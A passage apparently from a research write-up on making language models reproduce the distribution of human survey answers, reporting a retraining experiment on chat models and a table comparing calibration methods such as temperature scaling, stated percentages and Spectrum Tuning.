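In a further experiment, they started from the chat models' weights instead of the base models' and reached the same average divergence, 0.069, so a collapsed model can recover through retraining. However, the tuned models performed worse than chat models on standard tests, about as well as base models, and often failed to follow instructions such as a word limit. Better distributions also did not lead to much better predictions about individuals. Given a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, all nine models in the table predicted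 the next one correctly between 39% and 44% of the time.

### The methods compared

In the next table, "no" under "keeps the mean" isn't necessarily a fault, since a method can only correct a wrong mean by changing it. The last column covers only the method itself, not any survey answers that a researcher adds to the prompt.

| Method | Can reorder options | Keeps the mean | Works without model weights | Works without human data |
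|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | No | No | Yes, if the interface reports probabilities or allows a high enough T | No, fitting T takes survey answers |
| Mean-preserving correction | Sometimes, but only according to scale position | Yes | Yes, if the interface reports probabilities | No, fitting T takes survey answers |
| Stated percentages | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sequence of answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
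| Training on survey results | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spectrum Tuning | Yes | No | No | No, but the data can come from other tasks |
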